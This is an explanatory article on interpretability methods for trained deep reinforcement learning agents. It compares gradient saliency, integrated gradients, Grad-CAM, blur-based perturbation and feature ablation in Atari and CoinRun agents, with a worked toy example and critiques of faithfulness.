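# Explaining trained deep reinforcement learning agents with saliency maps and gradients: methods, cost and limits

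## What it means to explain an agent after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number that the task's designers have tied to success. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn observations into actions. The network can work directly on raw images, but even a small one may contain more than half a million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the agent went left rather than right.

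Researchers explain an agent after training by studying how the trained network's outputs depend on its inputs, without changing the network. Most have worked with agents that play video games. The usual result is a saliency map, which gives each pixel or other input feature a score that estimates how much it mattered to an output.

### The agent and its numbers

A standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Each observation is the last four screens, converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. Two layers of small image filters and a layer of 256 units process these numbers. The network then outputs one number for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game). The reward is the change in the game score.

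The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers add up the future rewards into a return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The other basic quantities follow from it:

- The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
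- The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the policy.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) compares one action with the value of the state.

DQN outputs a Q-value for each action, and after training it takes the action with the largest one. Under this policy V(s) equals the largest Q-value, so the best action has an advantage of zero, as Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) note in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Other agents output the policy directly, as a raw score (a logit) for each action, which a further step converts into probabilities. Many of these agents also output an estimate of V. Both the Q-values and the estimates of V are the network's predictions of future reward, and they can be wrong.

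The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A training algorithm changes them after each batch of experience. In a "fixed network", training has ended and the weights stay constant. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "pretrained and static policy". The game still runs and the agent still acts, but the network is now an ordinary mathematical function that anyone with access to it can evaluate on any screen, including screens that no game would produce.

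A post-hoc explanation is computed from a finished network without changing or retraining it. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, contrast this with the "intrinsic" approach, which restricts the model's architecture so that its structure provides the explanation, as in a decision tree. They attribute the appeal of post-hoc methods largely to habit and convenience, because companies prefer off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about interpretability later. But the person explaining has no control over the model, so nothing guarantees that the explanation fits it. The distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic methods is common, though Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on a taxonomy for the field.

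### Three sources of information

The most accessible source of information about a fixed network is its input-output behaviour. An investigator can change part of the observation, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen, then run the network forward again and record how the outputs change. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that this requires no knowledge of the network's interior. It needs a separate forward pass for every change.

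Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals. The gradient of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. A single backward pass, from output to input, computes this rate for all 28,224 inputs of a DQN.

The remaining source is the weights together with the activations, which are the values each neuron takes for a particular observation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output among the neurons, working backwards layer by layer until every input has a share. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts saliency methods into three families that match these sources: perturbation, gradients and LRP.

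Yang and colleagues count LRP among the gradient methods, but there is a good reason to keep them apart. Two networks with different weights can give identical outputs for every possible input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradients of two such networks agree, while LRP can give them different maps. They consider this a defect, because a map should not depend on how training happened to arrive at a function. It also means that LRP uses information that neither the outputs nor their gradients contain.

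### A toy agent

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how these sources can disagree. The agent has two inputs, x₁ for the ball and x₂ for the score displayed on the screen, and two actions:

Q_left = 5·x₂ + 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)

Q_right = 5·x₂ + 0.5

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if the argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The ball's part of Q_left, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), comes from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues. It rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x₁. In the state (2, 1) the agent goes left. The table gives the values in that state and with one of the inputs set to 0.

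| State (x₁, x₂) | Q_left | Q_right | Q_left − Q_right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2, 1) | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | left |
| Ball set to 0 (0, 1) | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | right |
| Score set to 0 (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left |

Removing the ball makes the agent go right, while removing the score does not change its action, so the action depends on the ball. But the gradient of Q_left in the original state is 0 for the ball and 5 for the score, so a saliency map made from this gradient would highlight the score and not the ball.

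The ball's gradient is zero because x₁ = 2 lies on the flat part of the curve, where a small change has no effect but a large one does. This problem, called saturation, violates a basic requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input differs from a reference input in a single feature, and the outputs also differ, that feature should get a nonzero attribution. The reference input, or baseline, represents the absence of whatever one wants to explain; for images they suggest a black picture. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the change in that feature. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the ball's gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 over a change of 2. The ball gets an attribution of 1 and the score gets 5, which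 add up to the full rise in Q_left from 0 to 6.

Integrated gradients still rank the score five times higher than the ball for Q_left, and so does setting inputs to 0, which lowers Q_left by 5 for the score and by 1 for the ball. These figures are correct, because Q_left estimates the reward ahead if the agent goes left, and that depends heavily on the score. But the score affects Q_right just as much, so it cancels out when the two are compared. For the difference Q_left − Q_right, both methods give 1 for the ball and 0 for the score, so the ranking depends on which output we explain. Plain gradients still fail on the difference, because saturation makes its gradient zero for both inputs.

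Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in a real agent. Their dueling network estimates state value and advantages in separate branches, and they made gradient maps of both on the driving game Enduro. The value maps highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage maps showed little unless a car was immediately ahead, when steering makes a difference.

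Altering the inputs also has weaknesses. If an investigator replaces the ball's value of 2 with 1 instead of 0, neither Q-value changes, and the ball appears irrelevant. The test works only if the replacement value represents "no ball" for this particular network. It can also fail when inputs are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. An Atari agent that receives four nearly identical screens could well have similar redundancies.

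An altered input may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because an important feature is missing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) lists this as a known problem of all methods that erase parts of the input.

### Attention weights and faithfulness

The literature on agents often calls a saliency map an "attention map", and Beylier and colleagues refer throughout to an agent's attention. In a more technical sense, attention refers to a calculation inside some networks. Their attention layers compute weights that determine how much each part of an intermediate result contributes to the next step. The network computes these weights as it runs, whereas an investigator computes a saliency map afterwards.

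Bastings and Filippova argue against using attention weights, which assign one number to each part of the input, to find out which inputs mattered. Saliency methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point along it, where earlier layers may already have mixed information from several inputs. This concern applies to any network with layers below the attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a range of language tasks and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance. They could also find very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. The first result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because gradients can themselves be poor measures of importance. Both results come from language models, and later critics disputed whether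 they rule out attention as explanation altogether.

A saliency map from any method can look right and still misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Their example is an invented text system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps show how the system reached its answer. The same mistake is possible with an agent that plays Pong. A map that highlights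 the ball and paddle matches how a person would play, but this isn't evidence that the network uses either.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to built-in explanations, so a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. They also think it futile to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is simpler than the model, loses information, and so will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. The toy agent suggests also asking what the map is meant to explain. Its gradient map is entirely accurate about how small input changes affect Q_left, but it doesn't explain why the agent goes left.

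### Why decisions in sequence are harder to explain than image labels

At any single step, an agent's network has the same form as an image classifier, taking in many numbers and outputting a few. Gajcin and Dusparic say this is why methods developed for images carry over to agents so easily. The difficulty comes from the context of each step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) contrasts a classifier, which treats each input separately, with an agent, whose states are linked in time and serve a goal.

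A reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to it, as Mnih and colleagues note. Training passes the reward back to earlier states and actions, so an important action may bring no reward of its own. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) singles out this complication. The trained network keeps a preference for the action but no record of how that preference arose. A Q-value of 6, for example, summarizes the future rewards the agent expects in a single number. A saliency map can show which pixels that number depends on, but not which future events it represents.

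The current screen also shows only part of the situation. A single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, which is partly why DQN receives four. Some agents have a recurrent network, which carries information forward from much earlier steps, so part of the cause of an action may be missing from any saliency map of the current screen. Gajcin and Dusparic use the example of an agent that must pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. If someone asks why the agent goes right, the useful answer is that it collected the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is on the right.

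An agent's actions also affect which states it faces next. Mnih and colleagues observe that when the preferred action is to move left, the data for further training come mostly from the left-hand side. Similarly, when a trained agent plays, the screens it encounters depend on its earlier choices. An investigator who averages saliency maps over screens from the agent's own games therefore learns about the network in those situations, but perhaps little about how it would respond in others.

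Finally, an action has no correct label to compare it with. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that methods which account for the action output explain the network and not the agent, which was trained to maximize reward. In one of their examples, an agent trained to catch the middle ball and an agent trained to avoid the left ball both move right, and they expect both agents to get the same map. This is doubtful, because the agents have different weights, and deleting the left ball should change the output of the agent that avoids it much more than the output of the other. Their driving example is better. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids the oncoming car and earns the same reward, but a method that has to account for the exact value will also highlight whatever part of the scene determined the extra 0.03.

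## Gradient maps, from deep Q-networks to CoinRun

A backward pass computes gradients at every layer of a network, from the output back to the input. Researchers studying trained agents have mainly used the gradients at the input pixels, the last convolutional layer (the last layer of image filters), and a middle hidden layer whose units respond to recognisable objects. Pixel gradients give the most detailed maps, but a single pixel means little on its own, and the maps tend to be noisy.

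### Gradients at the input pixels

The simplest gradient map takes one output and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) calls this Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. Wang and colleagues made their Enduro maps this way, with one formula for each branch of the dueling network:

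Value map: |∇ₛ V(s)|

Advantage map: |∇ₛ A(s, a\*)|, where a\* is the action with the largest advantage

Each map takes one backward pass from its branch. Because the map has the same shape as the input, Wang and colleagues could put it in the red channel of a colour image and the original frames in the green and blue channels. Red marks the pixels with the largest gradients. Taking the absolute value removes the gradient's sign, so a red car could be raising or lowering the estimate.

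One of their measurements, from the submarine game Seaquest, shows why separate maps are useful. After training with a variant of DQN, the best and second-best actions differed in Q-value by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A map of a single Q-value in such a network probably reflects the state value far more than the small difference that determines which action the agent takes.

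The two branches do not separate these quantities perfectly, though. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (mean of A over all actions)

Averaging both sides over the actions cancels the advantage terms, so the branch labelled V is the mean of the Q-values, not the value of the best action. Adding the same screen-dependent amount to every advantage leaves the Q-values unchanged, so a gradient map of the raw advantage branch could highlight pixels that have no effect on the agent's choice. Wang and colleagues accept that the branches lose some of their original meaning under this formula, but they preferred it because it made training more stable.

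In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) computed Jacobian maps for DQNs that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 game states and arranged them on a chart so that states with similar activations in the last hidden layer lay close together. Clicking on a point showed the game screen for that state and its saliency map.

Zahavy and colleagues selected three Seaquest states with a diver available for rescue. In one, the map highlighted the diver, but the agent was shooting at it. In another, the map highlighted both the diver and an enemy, and in the third it missed the diver. They concluded that the agent had not understood that divers should be collected and that it sometimes mistook them for enemies. The maps alone do not support that conclusion, because a highlighted diver shows only that the prediction is sensitive to those pixels. Two other observations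 support it better. The agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two of the six divers needed for the bonus.

Zahavy and colleagues also proposed that the network relied too heavily on the score displayed in Breakout and failed to recognise the second screen of bricks as the same game. Each of the game's two screens is worth 448 points, and the second looks like the first except for the score. DQNs of the time reached around 450 points, and the maps highlighted the digits of the score. The idea is plausible, but a score can also raise all the Q-values together without affecting the action, as in the toy agent. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels, which would test the idea properly.

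According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers typically make saliency maps for a single agent in a few states and interpret them by eye.

### Two complaints and two repairs

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six gradient methods on agents that played Breakout and Seaquest. They judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging because the maps mixed the important objects with so much noise. The noise comes partly from the ReLU units, which make the network piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump when a small change in the input crosses from one linear piece to the next.

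SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces the noise by averaging. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) describes the procedure: add random noise to the input, compute a map, repeat, and average the maps. For n noisy copies the formula is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ)

where M is the ordinary gradient map and each εᵢ is a fresh sample of noise. The average describes a neighbourhood of the screen and no longer the screen itself, and the user has to decide how large that neighbourhood is. In the toy agent, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would lift the ball's gradient from 0 to about 0.16, while a standard deviation of 0.3 would leave it at practically 0. The noisy copies are also screens that the game never displays, and each one needs its own backward pass.

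In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a gradient back only if its input was positive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative gradient to zero at each ReLU. This keeps only the paths that push the output up at every step, which removes much of the clutter in the map. But the result is no longer the gradient of the network's output. A neuron that lowers a Q-value when an enemy approaches has a negative gradient, so its contribution disappears, even though the agent may depend on it.

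A more serious objection comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. According to Rosynski and colleagues, the results indicated that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, much as an edge detector would, and does not show what the network has learned. They reject this conclusion for reinforcement learning. In their experiments, guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps and highlighted some fish much more than others, which a plain edge detector would not do.

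That is some evidence, but their list of experiments includes no test with random weights. One of their results even suggests the opposite. They saved a Seaquest network after 325 episodes, when it had chosen 75% of its actions at random, and gradients had already begun to form around the game's objects. Their hybrid of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the most readable maps of this barely trained network, yet it showed nothing on the same agent after 5,300 episodes. Rosynski and colleagues see the maps as a way to detect learning up to five times sooner than rewards do. But they have no map of a completely untrained network for comparison, so the objects might be visible simply because they are on the screen.

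The other standard complaint, made by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, is that gradients can correspond to changes in the input that have no physical meaning. A gradient describes slight changes to individual pixels, but when the ball moves in a real game, a whole group of pixels changes completely. Rosynski and colleagues reply that this is not always a problem, since their maps did highlight recognisable objects. But a map can highlight the ball even when the change it describes could never occur in the game.

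SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation do not address this complaint, and the CoinRun study described below shows what following such directions can produce. Its researchers started from random noise and repeatedly changed the image in the direction that increased a chosen neuron's activation. This procedure yields recognisable patterns for an image classifier, but for the CoinRun agent it gave only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer. The researchers suspect that the agent identifies objects by small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that works on real game screens but behaves unpredictably on other images.

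### Memorised policies and programming errors

Rosynski and colleagues wanted to identify agents that score well without learning to respond to the game. One of their Seaquest agents, a dueling network, stayed at a certain depth and shot left or right whenever something appeared there. Guided backpropagation from its advantage branch showed strong gradients around a fish at that depth and hardly any around two fish elsewhere. Another agent, trained with A3C, had learned the same habit. A3C's network outputs both a policy (the actor) and a state value (the critic), and the critic's gradients were strong for fish at the agent's depth and almost absent for fish elsewhere.

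They concluded that the dueling agent had memorised its behaviour and would hardly react if, for example, a fish swam diagonally across the screen, but they did not report changing the game to test this. "Memorised" may also be too strong, since the agent does respond to fish at its own depth and the others pose no immediate danger. Anyone watching it play could have noticed that it never left the band. The map also shows that fish outside the band barely affected the network's output in the state shown.

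Their debugging cases are more convincing because the faults could be confirmed in the code. One network scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as well as a comparable network, so its score didn't reveal a problem. When they mapped the two branches separately, the gradients of the value branch were strong but chaotic. They found two programming errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the branches merged. In an A3C network that failed to learn, no gradient reached the input from the output. They traced the blockage to one type of layer, and the agent began to learn once they replaced it. A missing gradient needs little interpretation here because the network also needs gradients to train.

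### Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) comes from image classification and stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records where on the screen the filter responded. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied the method to the actor of A3C agents:

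1. Run the network on a screen and take hᵃ, the logit of the chosen action a.
2. Compute the gradient of hᵃ with respect to every activation Lᵏᵢⱼ, where k is the feature map and i, j the position in it.
3. Average these gradients over the Z positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂hᵃ/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and apply an activation function: ELU(Σₖ αₖLᵏ).
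5. Enlarge the result to the size of the screen and lay it over the image.

The original method uses ReLU in step 4, which deletes every region that counts against the action. ELU instead compresses negative sums to values between −1 and 0. Step 1 uses the logit rather than the action probability, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the agent is almost certain of its choice. Such small gradients may be why Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply those of their A3C actor by 250 to make them visible in Breakout. But a map of a single logit, like one of a single Q-value, also highlights whatever raises the scores of all actions equally.

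Weitkamp and colleagues compared fully trained agents with agents trained for less time. To avoid favouring either agent's habits, one of the researchers played an episode of each game, and the team computed maps for those screens. In Pong, the fully trained agent won every game 21–0 with a single trick shot, after which it withdrew to a corner. The less trained agent followed the ball, and in three frames its map highlighted the ball as the agent moved up to meet it.

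In the shooting game BeamRider, both agents wasted their three torpedoes at the start of every level. When the human player kept the torpedoes, the map kept highlighting their icons in the corner of the screen, and in 219 of 300 frames the fully trained agent chose one of the "up" actions that fire them. The map matches the behaviour, but erasing the icons would show whether they cause the agent to fire. In Seaquest, the agent ran out of oxygen without surfacing and the map did not highlight the oxygen bar, so Weitkamp and colleagues suggested that the agent had never connected the two.

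Rosynski and colleagues' findings a year later cast doubt on the Seaquest reading. Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen bar or the collected divers in any of their Seaquest agents. But guided backpropagation highlighted the bar clearly in their best agent, which did surface for air, and also highlighted it in an agent that had never learned to surface. So an agent may well detect low oxygen without having learned how to respond, and Grad-CAM can miss the bar whether or not the agent has learned to surface. They got their best Grad-CAM results from the first convolutional layer. In higher layers, the positions were less accurate and the maps were more often inverted, highlighting everything except the objects.

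Weitkamp and colleagues also found inverted maps. In one Pong frame, the map covered the field but not the ball, and they thought this might still indicate some pattern. They suggested that highlights were scattered in Seaquest because the agent was indifferent between actions. Explanations like these can make almost any map fit the agent. Weitkamp and colleagues left quantitative evaluation to future work.

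Grad-CAM also has trouble showing which object led to an action. Rosynski and colleagues expected it to emphasise the fish that the agent was fleeing or attacking, but saw no such connection, and they suspected that the averaging of gradients was the cause. To see how this could happen, suppose a filter responds to two fish with activation 1 each, but only the first fish affects the chosen action, so the gradients are 0.8 and 0. Averaged over these two positions, the filter's weight is 0.4, and both fish get a score of 0.4. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which would give scores of 0.8 and 0. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes HiResCAM as more faithful and finer-grained.

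For robot agents, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with occlusion, which covers part of the image. In the researchers' subjective judgement, occlusion gave the most interpretable maps, and some of the Grad-CAM maps were hard to interpret. Integrated gradients worked better with the average of all images in the dataset as a baseline than with a black image.

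### Integrated gradients inside a CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on it for about 2 billion time steps. The network receives a single 64 by 64 colour image and outputs a policy and a state value. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimates the probability of finishing the level, with a slight discount for time.

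They applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers. Call the activations of that layer A(x), and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. In practice they approximated the integral with ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Every channel (the output of one filter) gets a number at every position. Up to the error of this approximation, the numbers add up to V(x) − F(0), and F(0) was of the same order as the average value. A positive number is therefore good news about the agent's chances and a negative number is bad news. The method still passes through unrealistic territory, since probably no screen produces the layer's activations at, say, 30% of their strength.

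The layer has 32 unlabelled channels. To find features, Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand screens sampled from the agent's games, then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns. The technique requires non-negative numbers, so they first separated the positive and negative attributions. Each resulting pattern is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of channels. Factorising attributions rather than activations favours features that affect the value over those that merely respond often.

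They named the features by hand, looking at the image patches that activated each direction most strongly and writing a label such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" or "enemy moving left". Some labels are simplifications. The coin feature also responds to a white square in the top left corner, which the game displays when the agent is running right at full speed.

These features could account for individual errors. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the grey-blue crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

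Other attributions made less sense, such as a buzzsaw feature that had a positive and a negative attribution at neighbouring positions in one screen. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game cause this. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the end of a level should raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The predictions would be much the same, but the attributions would differ. The same correlation makes it hard to tell from a positive attribution whether the coin matters as the goal or as a sign that the level is about to end.

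### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the direction of a feature, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. They made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

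| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the first edited network, failures from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold. In the second, failures from left-moving enemies rose about 29-fold, and failures from right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

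Checking a map for faithfulness requires something to compare it with. One solution is to study a system whose workings are completely known, such as the simulated Atari console in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026). Hilton and colleagues instead derived a prediction from their explanation. If the feature labelled "buzzsaw" carries information about buzzsaws to the rest of the network, removing it should cause collisions with buzzsaws and leave other skills intact. If it represented walls or some background pattern, the failures would show up elsewhere or not at all. Looking at a map tests only its plausibility, whereas removing the feature could have shown that the label was wrong. The two edited networks also served as controls for each other, and the test covered thousands of complete levels instead of a few chosen screens.

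Hilton and colleagues had found the features from attributions to the network's value output, but the test measured collisions, which depend on the policy. The value and policy outputs share all but the last layer of the network, and the edit shows that the policy relies on the same features.

The edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were made invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so an agent that could not see buzzsaws at all should fail about as often. The edited agent failed only 12.76%. Repeating the edit produced at most about 50% blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws that the maps did not reveal. The experiment also provides little evidence about the size or sign of the attribution on a given screen, so it does not explain why a buzzsaw occasionally receives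 positive attribution.

Hilton and colleagues also used the method on agents that had memorised their levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those, but 62% to 64% of new ones. Their features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value rose smoothly, which suggested that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Two researchers then judged what share of the features made sense in agents trained on different numbers of levels. The average was 20% for 100 levels and 84% for 100,000. The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues propose that understandable features arise when training is varied enough, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

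### Gradient analyses from 2025 and 2026

Gradients have also been used to explain agents outside games. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) analyses a trained policy for industrial compressed-air systems. It computes |∂π/∂sⱼ|, the sensitivity of the control action to each input j, and averages it over many states, which gives each input a single score that doesn't depend on a few chosen moments. The absolute value hides whether an input raises or lowers the action, and an input can look unimportant if it is usually saturated. The scores also depend on units. Expressing a pressure in millibars instead of bars divides its gradient by 1,000, so a ranking makes sense only if the inputs have comparable scales. The study also uses SHAP, which averages the change in output from adding a feature to every possible subset of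 the others and so can detect effects that a local gradient misses.

Correlated inputs remain a problem for gradient methods because a learned network can be sensitive to an input that merely accompanies the cause. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) used gradients from a learned model of the environment, rather than from the agent's own network, to find which parts of an observation an agent's actions can influence. When the researchers added distractors that moved in step with the controllable parts, about half of the selected inputs were distractors.

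*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) places integrated gradients in a family of methods that follow a path from baseline to input and divide each small change in the output among the features. Integrated gradients divide it roughly in proportion to each feature's gradient, and a related method, IDGI, divides it in proportion to the squared gradient. In the toy agent, squaring would reduce the ball's attribution for Q_left from 1 to about 0.13, while the total would stay at 6. So requiring attributions to add up to the change in output does not determine how large each one should be.

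*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) extends the hidden-layer approach to language models that generate reasoning step by step. It attributes the expected reward of the whole answer, such as a reward for correctness, to components of the model's internal representation. Correctness itself has no useful gradient, since an answer is either right or wrong, but expected reward does, because the probability of each possible answer changes smoothly as the representation moves from a baseline to its actual value. The attributions add up to the difference in expected reward between the baseline and the actual representation. Unlike a map of a single action, they cover the result of a whole sequence of choices, though the expected reward generally has to be estimated from many sampled answers.

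## Blurring the screen to find what an Atari agent uses

A gradient map shows how tiny changes to individual pixels affect the network's outputs. Greydanus and colleagues objected that such changes often have no physical meaning, so they instead blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the outputs changed.

The agents were trained with A3C, so each network has an actor and a critic. Unlike DQN, the network receives only one screen at a time, cropped, converted to greyscale and reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers process the screen and pass the result to an LSTM, a recurrent layer with 256 units. Earlier screens can affect the agent's choice only through the LSTM's memory.

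### From a blurred patch to a score

To score the position (i, j) on a screen I, Greydanus and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Blur the whole screen with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Call the result A.
2. Make a mask M, a bell-shaped spot centred on (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Its value is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 five pixels away and about 0.14 ten pixels away.
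3. Blend the two images, pixel by pixel: Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The blend matches the blurred screen at the centre of the spot and the original far away from it.
4. Run the network on I and on Φ and compare the two lists of logits, π(I) and π(Φ): S = ½‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖². This is half the sum of the squared changes.

They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 forward passes instead of 6,400. Then they enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

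Greydanus and colleagues compute a separate map for the critic, using the score ½(V(I) − V(Φ))², and draw the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. For display, their published notebook multiplies the actor's scores by 200 and the critic's by 100, so a bright blue patch beside a faint red one does not mean that the region matters more to the actor.

The method blurs regions of the screen instead of painting them grey because painting adds information as well as removing it. A grey square has edges and a colour, and might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads its pixels out, which makes its position less certain. But blurring an evenly black region changes nothing, so the region scores zero even if the agent depends on it being empty.

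They scored logits because action probabilities gave less sharp maps. But logits can change without affecting the action. In the toy agent, setting the displayed score to 0 lowers both outputs by 5, for a saliency of ½(25 + 25) = 25. Setting the ball to 0 lowers one output by 1, for a saliency of 0.5. The displayed score's saliency is fifty times the ball's, although only the ball changes the action. The formula adds up changes in all the logits without singling out the chosen action, and in later tests, the maps depended only weakly on the output layer's weights. Squaring the changes also removes their sign, as taking the absolute value does in a gradient map.

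### A gradient in a chosen direction

Greydanus and colleagues argue that their score approximates a gradient in a visually meaningful direction. Rearranging the blend gives Φ = I + d, where d = M ⊙ (A − I) is the change that the blur makes to the screen. If d is small, the logits change by roughly J·d, where J is the Jacobian, so

S ≈ ½‖J·d‖² = ½‖d‖² · ‖J·v‖²

where v is d scaled to length 1. The last factor is the squared rate at which the logits change as the screen moves in the direction v. An ordinary gradient can point in any direction, but v always corresponds to blurring one place. They hypothesise that this restriction makes the maps easier to interpret.

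The evidence for this hypothesis is a visual comparison with Jacobian maps, which can show that a saliency map looks plausible but not that it is faithful to what the agent uses. Like all erasure methods, blurring also has the problem of giving the agent unfamiliar inputs, such as a half-blurred ball, which never appears in Pong.

The score can be more useful where the approximation fails. When saturation hides an object's effect from a true directional gradient, as with the ball in the toy agent, a blur that largely erases the object can still reveal that effect.

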